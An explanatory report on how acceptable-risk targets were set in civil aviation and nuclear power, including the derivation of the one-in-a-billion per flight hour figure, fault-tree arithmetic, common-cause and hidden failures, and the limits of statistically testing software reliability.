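# Acceptable risk levels in aerospace and nuclear safety: how they changed, what changed them, and what they offer AI policy

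## What an acceptable risk level is and how it is measured

An acceptable risk level is a probability of harm that a regulator, a designer or the public will allow from an activity. Civil aviation and nuclear power both have written numerical levels, so people who want numerical limits for artificial intelligence look to them as models.

Under aviation's best-known safety target, each failure of an aircraft's systems that would kill several people, usually with loss of the aircraft, should have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per hour of flight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, gives manufacturers this figure as guidance, which has not changed since the 1970s, according to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024). Flying has nonetheless become much safer. In research at MIT, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra found one passenger death for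 every 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–1977 and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–2022, an improvement of about 39-fold, according to MIT News' *Study* (2024).

A risk target can stay fixed while the death rate falls because the two are different quantities. A target is the maximum failure or accident probability that a regulator or designer allows. A calculated risk is the probability that analysts estimate for a design, usually before there is enough experience to check it. An observed rate is the number of accidents in service divided by exposure, meaning the number of flights, flight hours, boardings or years of reactor operation in which an accident could have happened. The 39-fold improvement is in an observed rate, while the one-in-a-billion figure is a target for calculated risks. The FAA says its values are not goals or expectations for the accident rate.

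A calculated risk can be wrong for years without anyone finding out, because no new aircraft type enters service with anything close to a billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Observed rates are facts, but for rare accidents they are based on very few events. Barnett and Reig Torra sorted countries into three groups by safety record. In the two safer groups, 153 passengers died in 2018–2022, 123 of them on one China Eastern flight in 2022. Without that crash, the death rate for those countries would have been about a fifth of what it was.

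### Units and conversions

Safety documents give small probabilities as powers of ten. One in a thousand is 10^-3, one in a million is 10^-6 and one in a billion is 10^-9. The FAA classifies failures by their probability per flight hour. "Probable" failures lie between about 10^-3 and 10^-5, "remote" ones between 10^-5 and 10^-7, and "extremely remote" ones between 10^-7 and 10^-9. Failures at or below about 10^-9 are "extremely improbable".

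Each tenfold reduction in a risk prevents less harm than the one before, but writing risks as powers of ten makes the reductions look equally valuable. Teaching material from the Open University warns that audiences need to understand that going from 10^-3 to 10^-4 removes 90 percent of the risk. If a million people faced these yearly risks of death, that step would prevent 900 deaths a year, and the next step, to 10^-5, would prevent 90.

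A probability also needs a unit of exposure, which varies by industry. Reactor analysts measure risk per reactor-year, which is one reactor operating for one year, while aircraft certification measures it per flight hour. Barnett prefers deaths per boarding to deaths per passenger mile or accidents per flight hour, because a passenger about to board wants to know the odds of dying on that trip.

Take a reactor first. Core damage frequency is the expected number of accidents per reactor-year in which the fuel overheats and is badly damaged, and 10^-4 is a common yardstick for it. For one reactor that means one accident in 10,000 years, which sounds like never. The world has about 400 power reactors, however, so the expected number of accidents per year is

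400 × 10^-4 = 0.04,

or one every 25 years. This is an average and not a schedule. If accidents strike independently at that rate, the chance of at least one in any given 25 years is about 63 percent. Anyone judging whether 10^-4 is strict enough has to decide whether they are asking on behalf of a plant's neighbours or of the whole world.

The same multiplication works for aircraft. The FAA defines the average probability per flight hour as the number of times a failure is predicted to happen over the entire life of all aircraft of a type, divided by the total hours they will fly. Multiplying the rate by the hours therefore gives back the expected number of events. Suppose a manufacturer builds 5,000 aircraft and each flies 60,000 hours. The fleet flies 300 million hours, and a failure with a probability of 10^-9 per hour has an expected count of

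3 × 10^8 × 10^-9 = 0.3.

There is about a one-in-four chance that the failure happens at least once. If it destroys the aircraft every time, the expected loss is 0.3 aircraft. This figure covers only one kind of failure, and an airliner has many that could bring it down. If their combined rate were 10^-7 per hour, the same fleet's expected loss would be 30 aircraft.

A fault that matters only at touchdown is as dangerous on a one-hour flight as on a ten-hour one. For failures tied to one phase of flight, the FAA therefore applies the requirement per flight, and manufacturers convert the risk to an hourly figure by dividing by one hour, however long the flight is. Otherwise, a manufacturer could spread a landing risk of 5 × 10^-9 over a five-hour flight, get 10^-9 per hour, and appear to meet the guidance.

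Comparing boardings with flight hours requires knowing how long flights last and what share of the people on board die in a fatal accident. If, purely for illustration, flights last two hours and fatal accidents kill half of those on board, one death per 13.7 million boardings corresponds to one fatal accident per 6.85 million flights, or about 7 × 10^-8 per flight hour. That rate is some 70 times the one-in-a-billion target, but it is not evidence that aircraft miss the target, because the target applies to one failure condition at a time. The observed rate includes every kind of accident, as well as deliberate attacks. Pilots' mistakes also contribute to it, although the FAA does not consider it feasible to assign a probability to them in a safety analysis.

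Comparing the two industries fails for a similar reason, even when the arithmetic is right. A core damage frequency of 10^-4 per reactor-year is about 10^-8 per reactor-hour, roughly ten times the aviation figure. But the two figures measure different harms. A catastrophic failure condition in an aircraft kills people by definition, while core damage occurs inside a plant and does not always release radioactive material or kill anyone.

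### Grounds for calling a risk acceptable

These calculations cannot show that a risk is acceptable, so regulators and their advisers usually base that judgment on one or more of four grounds: comparison with everyday risks, parity with existing practice, benefits weighed against costs, and what people already tolerate.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which then licensed the country's nuclear installations, compared everyday risks for the general public in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992). The revised edition puts the yearly risk of death at 1 in 100 for five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend, and at 1 in 1,000 for high-risk groups in industries such as mining. A gas fire or explosion at home kills about 1 person in a million each year, and lightning kills 1 in 10 million, a level of risk most people ignore. These comparisons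 give readers some sense of what 10^-6 means, but they are weaker as a justification for accepting a risk. HSE concedes that people can view two hazards differently even when the chance of death is the same, because they dread some hazards more and have more choice about some. Counting deaths also treats a climber's fall and a cancer decades after exposure to radiation as equal losses, though the cancer takes fewer years of life.

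Parity with existing practice means that a new thing must be no more dangerous than what it replaces or adds to. When the FAA first attached probabilities to system failures, it mainly wanted to keep the growing number of safety-critical systems on aircraft from raising the chance of a catastrophic accident. This standard is modest and fairly easy to defend, since nobody has to say how much risk is right in the abstract. But it carries over whatever was wrong with the old level. If parity applies to the rate per flight, it also allows the number of crashes to double when the number of flights doubles.

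Weighing the benefit of a safety measure against its cost requires putting a monetary value on the harm it prevents. In 1980 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a body of experts that advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), tentatively proposed that plants should spend up to $1 million to avert one delayed death from cancer and up to $5 million to avert one early death. A $3 million modification would then be worth making if it were expected to prevent one early death, but not if it were expected to prevent one delayed cancer death. The duty to reduce risk "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), or in British law "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), rests on this kind of comparison. The result depends on the price put on a life, and on who pays and who benefits. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) gives the example of a dam, which endangers the people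 living near it while people further away share the benefits.

The appeal to what people already tolerate rests on the most ambitious theory. Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued in *Science* in 1969 that society had already shown, through trial and error, which risks it would take for which benefits, and that analysts could infer these choices from accident statistics. He assumed that national accident records reveal consistent patterns and that the preferences behind them last long enough to be useful for prediction. He estimated the risk and benefit of various activities and plotted one against the other. His two famous results were that people seemed willing to accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones, and that the acceptable risk seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so that an activity twice as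 beneficial could be eight times as dangerous.

*Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) reanalysed Starr's data and found that the curves depended heavily on how one handled the data, so a regulator could not rely on them to look up the acceptable risk of a new technology. Part of the evidence for the cube law was that miners in more dangerous jobs earned more. But a miner's wage mostly pays for the work, and once Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for basic labour, risk rose roughly in proportion to the extra pay. For voluntary activities, the best fit was a power of 1.8. The involuntary curve had only four points, one of which, natural hazards, had no estimated benefit, and without it the best fit was close to a sixth power. The refitted voluntary and involuntary curves crossed, so the factor of 1,000 looked speculative. Individual points could also change greatly with the method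 used to estimate them. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per American, while another reasonable method gave about $100.

Starr had attached caveats to these relationships, and Otway and Cohen blamed later users for treating the relationships as laws. They granted that the method has the advantage of studying decisions people actually made. Their deeper objection was that accident records show how dangerous an activity was, not how dangerous people thought it was when they took it up.

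In 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues instead asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and to say what level of risk would be acceptable for each. The members generally thought current risks were too high. Their ratings of existing risk showed little systematic relation to their ratings of benefit, though one would expect a relation if society had already struck the balance Starr described. People can put up with a risk without accepting it, for many reasons, including ignorance and the lack of an alternative.

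The 1978 study drew on 76 members of one organisation, who do not represent the public, and participants gave up nothing by telling a researcher that a risk should be lower. The results also support part of Starr's idea, since people do seem to allow more danger for more benefit. When the researchers used the risk levels that participants called acceptable, instead of existing levels, higher risk did go with higher benefit. But the results weaken the inference that people have agreed to a risk because they live with it.

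HSE later made a similar distinction between tolerating a risk and accepting it. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for the sake of some benefit, confident that somebody is controlling it and will reduce it further where possible. They accept a risk when they take it more or less as it stands. HSE added that the final judgement is not for experts alone, since other people have to bear the risk.

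### Limits and goals

A number chosen on any of these grounds can be a limit or a goal. A plant or aircraft that exceeds a limit should not operate, while missing a goal is a reason to look for improvements. People often use "target" for both, so it helps to check which one a regulator means.

Each rule on risk in the advisory committee's 1980 proposal had both an upper "nonacceptance" limit and a lower safety goal, according to NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025. For delayed cancer deaths, the limit was 10 for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, a little over a year's output from a large reactor, and the goal was fewer than two. A plant with five expected deaths over that output would have met the limit but missed the goal. The committee's cost test would then have helped decide which further improvements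 the owner had to make.

HSE describes British regulation of industrial risk in much the same way. Inspectors refuse some risks whatever the benefit. Other risks are so small that no further precaution is necessary. Operators must reduce the risks in between as far as is reasonably practicable, taking into account the benefits and the cost of further reduction.

### Calculating the risk, and allowing for error

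Applying a numerical limit to a reactor requires an estimate of how likely a rare accident is. The standard method is probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which lists the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and calculates their probabilities and consequences from the failure rates of parts.

Such calculations are least reliable where they assume that safeguards fail independently. A common-cause failure occurs when a single event, such as a fire or the loss of a shared power supply, disables several safeguards at once. If two pumps each fail once in a thousand demands, and they fail independently, both will fail together once in a million demands. But if 1 percent of one pump's failures also disable the other, both will fail together about once in 100,000 demands.

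Defence in depth is the practice of building successive independent barriers so that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon" (NRC, *Defense in depth*). American regulators relied on it before anyone could calculate a reactor's accident risk. The NRC (1999) still allowed its use where the uncertainties in a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) are too large to support a decision, especially uncertainties from accident sequences the analysts may have left out.

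## How civil aviation arrived at one in a billion per flight hour

Early airworthiness codes told designers how to build particular parts and contained no probabilities. Vincent (2021), in *Understanding 'one in a billion' in aircraft system safety assessments*, quotes a rule that began "Chain sprockets shall be guarded" and then required that the chain could not jam. Tye and Lloyd (1981) recall in *Is it Safe?* that regulators generally wrote separate requirements for each class of system and set no failure rates. Regulators allowed for failure by requiring, somewhat arbitrarily, a duplicate or a standby.

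These rules suited simple, self-contained systems, because the failure of one seldom affected another. The electrical system was an exception, since several other systems drew power from it. Part 4b of the Civil Air Regulations, the American code of the time, began to allow for such dependence by requiring that no "probable malfunction" disable a system needed for controlled flight or a safe landing, but it did not define "probable" with a number. FAA engineers applied the "single-fault criterion", asking what would happen if any one thing failed. The FAA's *System Design Analysis* (1982) calls the name a misnomer, because engineers also had to consider hidden faults and the further faults that a first one could cause.

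### Automatic landing

In the early 1960s, British engineers were preparing airliners to land automatically in fog. The equipment had many more connections and dependencies than earlier systems, so nobody could tell by inspection that it was safe. Regulators also found that specifying the parts would constrain designers too much. The Trident airliner used three separate channels, so that two could outvote a faulty third, while the VC10 used a duplicated system with monitoring. A rule requiring three channels would have excluded the VC10's design. A required level of safety could apply to both aircraft, and each manufacturer had to show that its design met it.

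In November 1961, the Air Registration Board, then Britain's airworthiness authority, issued a paper on requirements for automatic landing (cited in Tait, *Reliability, safety and civil aviation*, 1994). The board asked for no more than one accident in ten million landings. O. B. St. John, head of the government's Blind Landing Experimental Unit, called this standard of landing safety "a higher level than yet attained" in an address reported in *The necessity for all weather operations* (1969).

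Airlines had commercial reasons to want a system that could meet such a standard. Fog caused cancellations and diversions, and aircraft had to carry extra fuel to reach another airport. St. John estimated that on Concorde this fuel would probably exceed 10 percent of the aircraft's total weight, while the payload would be about 6 percent. But he thought airlines could not take advantage of more regular service until somebody could guarantee an extremely high standard of safety.

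Engineers could not get that guarantee from test landings. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the accident rate is below one in ten million per landing takes about 30 million accident-free landings. By 1980, Tridents had made only a little over 50,000 automatic landings in service. Engineers therefore had to calculate the risk from the failure rates of parts, and the target became a limit on that calculated risk.

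The number began as a working figure. Mayes (1968), in *Autolanding and Safety*, reported that the requirements for blind landing were still in the board's technical notes and drafts, not in the British Civil Airworthiness Requirements. Mayes, who worked for the equipment maker Smiths Industries, attributed this to the board's reluctance to devise arbitrary rules for such a new operation.

### The Concorde arithmetic

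For Concorde, British regulators extended the numerical approach from landing to all of the aircraft's systems. The FAA gives their reasoning in a short history, which can be set out in four steps:

1. Severe accidents from all causes happened about once per million flight hours, or 10^-6 per hour.
2. About 10 percent of them resulted from the aircraft's systems, which gives 10^-7 per hour.
3. Systems on a new aircraft should do no worse, so all its catastrophic failure conditions together should have a probability of no more than 10^-7 per hour.
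4. An aircraft has at most 100 such conditions, and each receives an equal share of the total, which gives 10^-9 per hour.

The Concorde standard, which Tait dates to July 1969, stopped at the third step. It set no number for an individual catastrophic condition because the regulators relied on fail-safe design, under which no single failure may cause a catastrophe. Certifying Concorde showed them that adding up every hazard to check the total was onerous and not very practical, so they added the fourth step in the British Civil Airworthiness Requirements to let manufacturers check each condition separately. The 10^-9 figure still did not apply to single failures that could cause a catastrophe, which remained unacceptable at any probability.

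Only the accident rate in the first step came from data, and the regulators rounded it to a power of ten. The 10 percent share was a rough estimate. The third step was a policy choice that applied the parity standard to systems. The 100 conditions and the equal division of risk among them were assumptions made for convenience, since there is no reason to expect a loss of flight controls and a fire to be equally hard to prevent.

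The final number is inversely proportional to the assumed count of conditions:

10^-7 ÷ 50 = 2 × 10^-9

10^-7 ÷ 500 = 2 × 10^-10

If an aircraft had 50 catastrophic conditions instead of 100, each could be twice as likely as the familiar target of 10^-9 per hour allows. That difference hardly matters in practice, because the FAA accepts calculated values up to three times that target as "on the order of" 10^-9. A count of 500 would matter, because at exactly 10^-9 each, the conditions would total 5 × 10^-7 per hour. That is five times the share the British allowed for systems, and half the rate of severe accidents from all causes that they started from. To stay within the British share, each condition would have to be five times less likely.

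The limit on each condition therefore keeps the total risk at the intended level only while the number of conditions stays near 100. This is awkward, because the FAA adopted probabilities mainly in response to the growing number of safety-critical systems. The total may be well below the sum of the limits, since a manufacturer can do better than 10^-9 on many conditions, but the method does not require anyone to calculate it.

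The starting accident rate is also uncertain. Vincent puts it at about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s. If systems caused 10 percent of those accidents, their share would be 4 × 10^-7 per hour. Vincent says regulators chose 10^-7 because they wanted new aircraft to be safer, while the FAA says the same figure only preserves the existing level of safety. The FAA's version fits the Concorde dates better, because a standard issued in 1969 cannot have been based on accident rates from the 1970s. Matching Vincent's rate exactly would have allowed 4 × 10^-9 for each condition. Both accounts arrive at 10^-9 from starting rates that differ fourfold, which suggests that regulators wanted a round number of about the right size and did not need a precise one.

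### The argument from a fleet's lifetime

The computer scientist John Rushby justifies the same number without using an accident rate. Suppose a manufacturer builds 100 aircraft of a type and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 33 years. The fleet then flies about 10^7 hours. If each aircraft has ten subsystems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failures, and none of these 100 kinds of failure should happen in the life of the fleet, then each kind can have a probability of no more than about 10^-9 per hour.

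Rushby drew on Lloyd and Tye's 1982 book *Systematic Safety*, which said that catastrophic system failures should "virtually never occur in the whole fleet life". Lloyd and Tye calculated that such a fleet would suffer one of the 100 catastrophic failures once in 30-odd years, which they considered close enough to "virtually never". Ladkin (2024) quotes the passage in *Difference between software reliability and astrology*.

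A total risk of 10^-7 per hour over 10^7 hours gives an expected count of one catastrophe and about a 63 percent chance of at least one, so "never" is too strong. To be 95 percent sure of none, each condition would need a probability of about 5 × 10^-11 per hour. The argument works better for a single condition, which has only about a 1 percent chance of occurring in the life of that fleet. The FAA's definition of "extremely improbable" also applies to a single failure condition, one that is not expected to occur during the total operational life of all aircraft of one type.

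Fleets are now larger than the one in the example. Ladkin counts 1,115 Boeing 787s in service and more than 11,000 Boeing 737s delivered, though not all the 737s still fly. At 3,000 hours a year each, the 787s alone fly about 3.3 million hours annually. If each aircraft had 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, all exactly at the limit, one would occur somewhere in the fleet about every three years. A limit per flight hour allows more accidents as fleets grow, though the fleet-lifetime argument was about the number of accidents.

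### Severity classes

The British scheme also set limits for less serious failures. The worse a failure's effect, the rarer it had to be. The FAA now sorts failures into five classes by severity.

| Class | Effect on the aircraft | Effect on people | Highest permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None | Inconvenience | No requirement |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or capability | Passenger discomfort; slightly more work for the pilots | About 10^-3 |
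| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or capability | Physical distress, possibly injuries; significantly more work for the pilots | About 10^-5 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin or capability | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the pilots; pilots too strained to work reliably | About 10^-7 |
| Catastrophic | Usually loss of the aircraft | Two or more deaths | About 10^-9 |

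The permitted probability falls by a factor of 100 with each step up in severity, from minor failures to catastrophic ones. A failure that kills one passenger can count as hazardous rather than catastrophic, and the FAA then permits it 100 times as often as one that kills two. Manufacturers need not calculate probabilities for minor failures, because the FAA assumes that ordinary industry practice keeps them rare enough. The FAA's history explains how the limit for catastrophic failures was derived but gives no comparable derivation for the other limits.

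### From British requirements to American guidance

In 1970 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to require analysis of multiple faults as well as single ones, and introduced terms such as "extremely improbable" into its rule. Engineers could interpret these terms differently, and the FAA did not publish numerical values for them until September 1982. It did so in an advisory circular, which is not binding but describes an acceptable way to meet a regulation.

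The 1982 circular sorted an aircraft's functions into three groups. Failures of non-essential functions could be probable, meaning 10^-5 per hour or more. Failures of essential functions had to be improbable, meaning 10^-5 or less. Failures of critical functions, which the aircraft needed to continue safe flight and land, had to be extremely improbable, meaning 10^-9 or less. The FAA called these ranges goals and treated them as overlapping, because probability estimates are inexact.

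In its replacement circular of June 1988, the FAA classified failure conditions, rather than functions, as minor, major or catastrophic. As in 1982, the classification did not depend on whether regulations required the system. A required transponder might have only minor failure conditions, while an optional automatic landing system might have a catastrophic one. The limits of 10^-5 and 10^-9 stayed the same.

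One of the three classes, "major", covered everything from a significant increase in the pilots' workload to a state in which nobody could rely on them to fly accurately. Its permitted probabilities ranged from 10^-5 down to 10^-9, so manufacturers had to agree on a figure with the FAA for each major condition. The Joint Aviation Authorities, through which European regulators then worked together, used nearly the same guidance but kept the separate British "hazardous" class.

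Closing the remaining gaps between American and European rules took decades. The FAA gave the work to several groups from 1992, but their recommendations on hidden failures were inconsistent. Another group, appointed in 2006, produced a common set of criteria in 2010. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted those criteria in January 2020, and the FAA followed in August 2024, according to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024).

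Almost every organisation that commented on the FAA's proposal asked it to match the European text more closely. Manufacturers who sell on both sides of the Atlantic need approval from both regulators, and if the requirements differ, they have to show compliance twice for one design. The same duplicated work would discourage either regulator from changing the 10^-9 figure without the other.

### What tightened and what stayed the same

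The requirements accompanying the one-in-a-billion limit became stricter. The 2024 rule applies the general safety criteria to engine installations, which previously had their own, and requires manufacturers to account for the effect of a system failure on the aircraft's structure. The FAA also added a "hazardous" class, with a written limit of 10^-7, for severe failures that previously fell under "major". The definition of "catastrophic", which in 1988 covered failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, now covers any failure that would kill two or more people, even if the aircraft lands.

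Hidden failures received the most attention. The FAA acknowledged that its previous regulations allowed it to certify an aircraft in which a hidden failure and one other failure could together cause a catastrophe. The new rule limits the likelihood of such combinations and makes the maintenance tasks identified in the safety analysis mandatory.

The limit of 10^-9 for a catastrophic failure condition did not change. The FAA dates its guidance on using these values to the 1970s, but its first circular with numbers appeared in 1982, so it is probably referring to the values it inherited from the British. The FAA also says the values are not accident-rate goals. That is consistent with how it used the word "goals" in 1982, which was for the analysis of individual failure conditions and not for the number of crashes. A calculated probability below 10^-9 does not satisfy the rule if experience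 shows that the failure can happen.

The FAA says it keeps the values because the safety achieved in service "continues to be acceptable". It credits this to fail-safe design and engineering judgment as well as to the numerical values, so the record is weak evidence that 10^-9 was the right choice. This reasoning also departs from the original logic of parity. If severe accidents now happened once in ten million hours, and systems still caused a tenth of them, repeating the British calculation would give 10^-10 for each condition. Regulators have instead kept a limit based on the accident rate of the 1960s.

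### Military aircraft

British military aircraft have a looser target. *Design Safety Targets*, a regulation of the UK's Military Aviation Authority, sets a target of no more than one in a million per flying hour for the probability of losing an aircraft to a technical fault. The same limit applies separately to technical failures that lead to a death. Both figures are totals that cover the aircraft's structure and the weapons and equipment it carries as well as its systems, so the closest civil comparison is the British total of 10^-7 for systems rather than the 10^-9 for one condition. The military target is about ten times looser than that civil total, though it also covers more kinds of failure.

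A civil aircraft type that the armed forces use without modification should still meet its civil target. If they change its configuration or intended use, they have to agree a new target with the Military Aviation Authority (MAA). For historic aircraft, such as those of the Battle of Britain Memorial Flight, design or maintenance records may be too incomplete to support a number. Engineers then make a safety assessment and reduce the risk as low as is reasonably practicable. The MAA does not set numerical targets for software in any aircraft, because it does not consider this possible.

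## How manufacturers show that an aircraft system meets the target

No manufacturer can show by testing alone that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, because a billion hours is more than 114,000 years. Running many copies at once does not shorten the test enough. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates the time needed to test a system that may fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. Engineers would wait about 114,000 years on average for the first failure with ten copies on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. One failure is also too few for a good estimate, and the equipment is so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

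Manufacturers therefore test the parts and calculate the reliability of the whole system. The sociologist Downer (2017) explains in *The Aviation Paradox* that the calculation relies on redundancy: spare parts or channels that can take over when others fail. Twenty copies of a part can run for a combined 100,000 hours in seven months, so a laboratory can check a failure rate of roughly one per 100,000 hours. If two such parts work side by side and fail independently, the calculated chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion.

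### Listing functions and classifying failures

Manufacturers begin with a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers list what the aircraft and each of its systems must do and ask what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong. They start early in the design and revise the list as the design develops. Even a complicated system may go wrong in only a few ways that matter. In the FAA's example, equipment that predicts windshear (a sudden change in the wind) can give false alerts, give misleading information or stop predicting.

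Engineers then assign each failure condition to one of the five severity classes, from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic". They rely on judgment, sometimes supported by simulator or flight tests. They have to consider bad weather, the phase of flight and other failures that happen at the same time, since several minor failures can add up to a hazardous one. They may also assign a lower severity if the pilots can notice and correct the problem.

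A failure condition's severity class determines both how rare it must be and how much analysis it needs. For a major failure condition, the manufacturer can often rely on a similar system's good record or on a qualitative analysis. Hazardous and catastrophic conditions normally require a detailed analysis, usually with calculated probabilities. If engineers put a failure in too low a class, they apply too loose a limit and may also skip the analysis that would have exposed the mistake.

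### Building a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram that starts with one failure condition, such as the loss of all hydraulic power, and works down to the part failures that could cause it. Engineers multiply the probabilities of failures that must happen together, and add the probabilities when any one of several failures would be enough. Adding is accurate when the probabilities are small. To find causes that belong in the tree, engineers also use failure modes and effects analysis, in which they work upward from each part to determine what its failure would do.

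Suppose a system has two channels, either of which can do the job, and each has a probability of 10^-5 of failing in a given hour. If they fail independently, the probability that both fail in that hour is

10^-5 × 10^-5 = 10^-10,

which is ten times better than the target of 10^-9. Now suppose that one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both channels, such as a fire or a faulty shared sensor. The probability of losing both from a shared cause is

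10^-5 × 1/100 = 10^-7,

which is a hundred times worse than the target. The independent failures now hardly matter. A third channel with the same weakness would cut their contribution to 10^-15 and leave the total at about 10^-7. To reach 10^-9, engineers would have to ensure that no more than about one failure in 10,000 disabled both channels.

Testing is unlikely to reveal a dependence this small. Butler and Finelli considered almost the same case, in which analysts expect simultaneous failures at about 10^-10 per hour but the true rate is 10^-7. In 100 years of testing, the analysts would have about an 8 percent chance of seeing even one simultaneous failure. If they saw none, they might conclude that the channels were independent.

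The other inputs can be uncertain too. The FAA publishes probabilities for weather and flight conditions that manufacturers may use without further justification. It lists two figures for the probability that an aircraft gets into a condition requiring a stall warning during a flight: an older one of one in 100 and a newer one of four in a million. A manufacturer that multiplies by the newer figure gets a result 2,500 times lower than with the older one. The FAA asks manufacturers to justify their assumptions and to allow for uncertainty conservatively. It generally does not accept a calculation alone as proof that a failure is extremely improbable.

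### Looking for shared causes

Engineers search for shared causes in three ways. A zonal safety analysis examines the equipment in each part of the aircraft for failures that could damage something nearby. A particular risk analysis follows the effects of an event such as a bird strike, a burst tyre or a fire through every system it could reach. A common mode analysis looks for errors in specification, manufacture or maintenance that could affect supposedly independent parts in the same way.

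These searches depend on somebody thinking of the cause. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes a British Airways Boeing 747 that lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean in 1982 after flying through volcanic ash. The industry had considered a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault. The crew restarted the engines and landed safely. In another case, the same maintenance staff worked on all three engines of a Lockheed L-1011 and refitted the oil lines without the seals that prevent leaks. Several engines failed in flight.

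Separating the channels and building them differently reduces the problem. Experiments show that differently designed backups improve safety, but less than fully independent ones would. Regulators can also disagree about how much separation is enough. During certification of the Boeing 747-400, American and European officials had identically worded rules on separating redundant wiring but interpreted them differently, so Boeing built two versions of the aircraft.

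Adding spare parts can even increase the risk, because each added part can itself fail violently. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on a single engine but has very unreliable engines, each with a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight. One in ten of those failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of losing the aircraft is about 2.8 percent. With four, it rises to about 3.9 percent, because the added risk of an explosion outweighs the reduced risk of losing every engine.

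### The rule against single failures

US regulations add a fail-safe rule to the numerical limit. Designers must assume that each part will fail on some flight, however reliable it is, and show that the aircraft would survive. The FAA treats a group of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. So if losing both channels in the example above would be catastrophic, the shared cause would break the fail-safe rule as well as the numerical limit. The rule protects passengers even when the calculated probability is wrong, as long as somebody has identified the cause.

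The rule has exceptions. Separate regulations cover fragments thrown from a broken engine, for instance, because no design can stop every fragment. A manufacturer may also leave out a failure if "any knowledgeable, experienced person" would conclude that it simply would not occur, but it may not use probabilities to make that case. In 1989, an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 exploded and the debris cut all three hydraulic systems, leaving the pilots with almost no control. According to Downer, the aviation community had dismissed a triple hydraulic failure on the ground that any knowledgeable, experienced person would rule it out.

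### Hidden failures

A backup can fail without anyone noticing, because the aircraft does not need it until something else breaks. Downer gives the example of the Boeing 737's rudder control, which had a main moving part and a second in reserve. In 1995 the FAA criticised the design because the reserve part could fail unnoticed and leave the aircraft one failure away from disaster for long periods.

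An average probability can conceal this danger. If a few aircraft in a fleet are flying with a dead backup, their passengers face a much higher risk than the fleet average. The FAA's 2024 rule therefore requires manufacturers to eliminate significant hidden failures where practical, and otherwise to keep them from lasting long. Some catastrophes require only two failures, one of which could stay hidden for more than one flight. For these, the manufacturer must meet three further conditions:

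- It must show that adding more fault tolerance, such as a monitor or another backup, is impractical.
- Once the hidden failure has happened, the remaining risk of catastrophe must be no more than about 10^-5 per flight hour.
- The combined probability of the hidden failures that could pair with any one active failure must not exceed one in 1,000.

Just meeting the last two conditions would give 10^-5 × 10^-3 = 10^-8 per hour, ten times the target of 10^-9, which still applies. The manufacturer must therefore do better on at least one of the two conditions.

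In the FAA's worked example, seven combinations of failures could each cause the same catastrophe on a 2.5-hour flight. Their probabilities add up to about 2.2 × 10^-9 per flight, or 9 × 10^-10 per hour, which meets the target. However, three of the combinations do not meet the conditions for hidden failures. In one, a part fails four times in a million hours and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, so the chance that it is already broken can reach four in 1,000. Checking it every 250 hours would reduce that to one in 1,000.

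The FAA had proposed applying the one-in-1,000 limit to nearly all significant hidden failures. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that this would be burdensome in cases where it would take three or more failures to cause a catastrophe. The FAA kept the limit in the rule for cases where two failures would cause one. For the rest, it moved the limit to its guidance as one way to comply.

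### Why software is judged by how it was developed

Software fails when particular inputs trigger a mistake that was there from the start, not because it wears out. Identical copies contain the same mistakes. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, had two identical guidance computers. One shut down when its software produced a number too large for it to handle, and the second did the same milliseconds later, as Downer recounts. The rocket veered off course and broke up.

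The FAA accepts that testing every possible state of a complex system is impossible or impractical, so it allows manufacturers to use development assurance instead, a disciplined process for finding and correcting mistakes. Developers write down what the software must do, check that these requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the finished program meets them. The process is more rigorous where a malfunction would do more harm. The usual guidelines are in DO-178, an industry standard that the FAA recognises. This process gives reasons for confidence but no failure rate to put in a fault tree. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that the limit of 10^-9 for civil aircraft excludes software faults.

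Butler and Finelli examined whether statistics could show that software meets the target. One approach is to keep testing and repairing a program, plot the falling failure rate, and extend the line. In an experiment with six programs, one program's chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the required level, and finding the 23rd mistake alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. Across all six programs, this time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

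Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority's output. If each version fails once in a million runs, the program runs once a second, and the versions fail independently, the system's failure rate is about 10^-8 per hour. If they don't fail independently, the rate could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100 per hour. In the best-known experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli add that such experiments can disprove independence but cannot establish it at the level aircraft need, because the tests would take too long. They conclude that people must either weaken the requirement or give up measuring whether software meets it.

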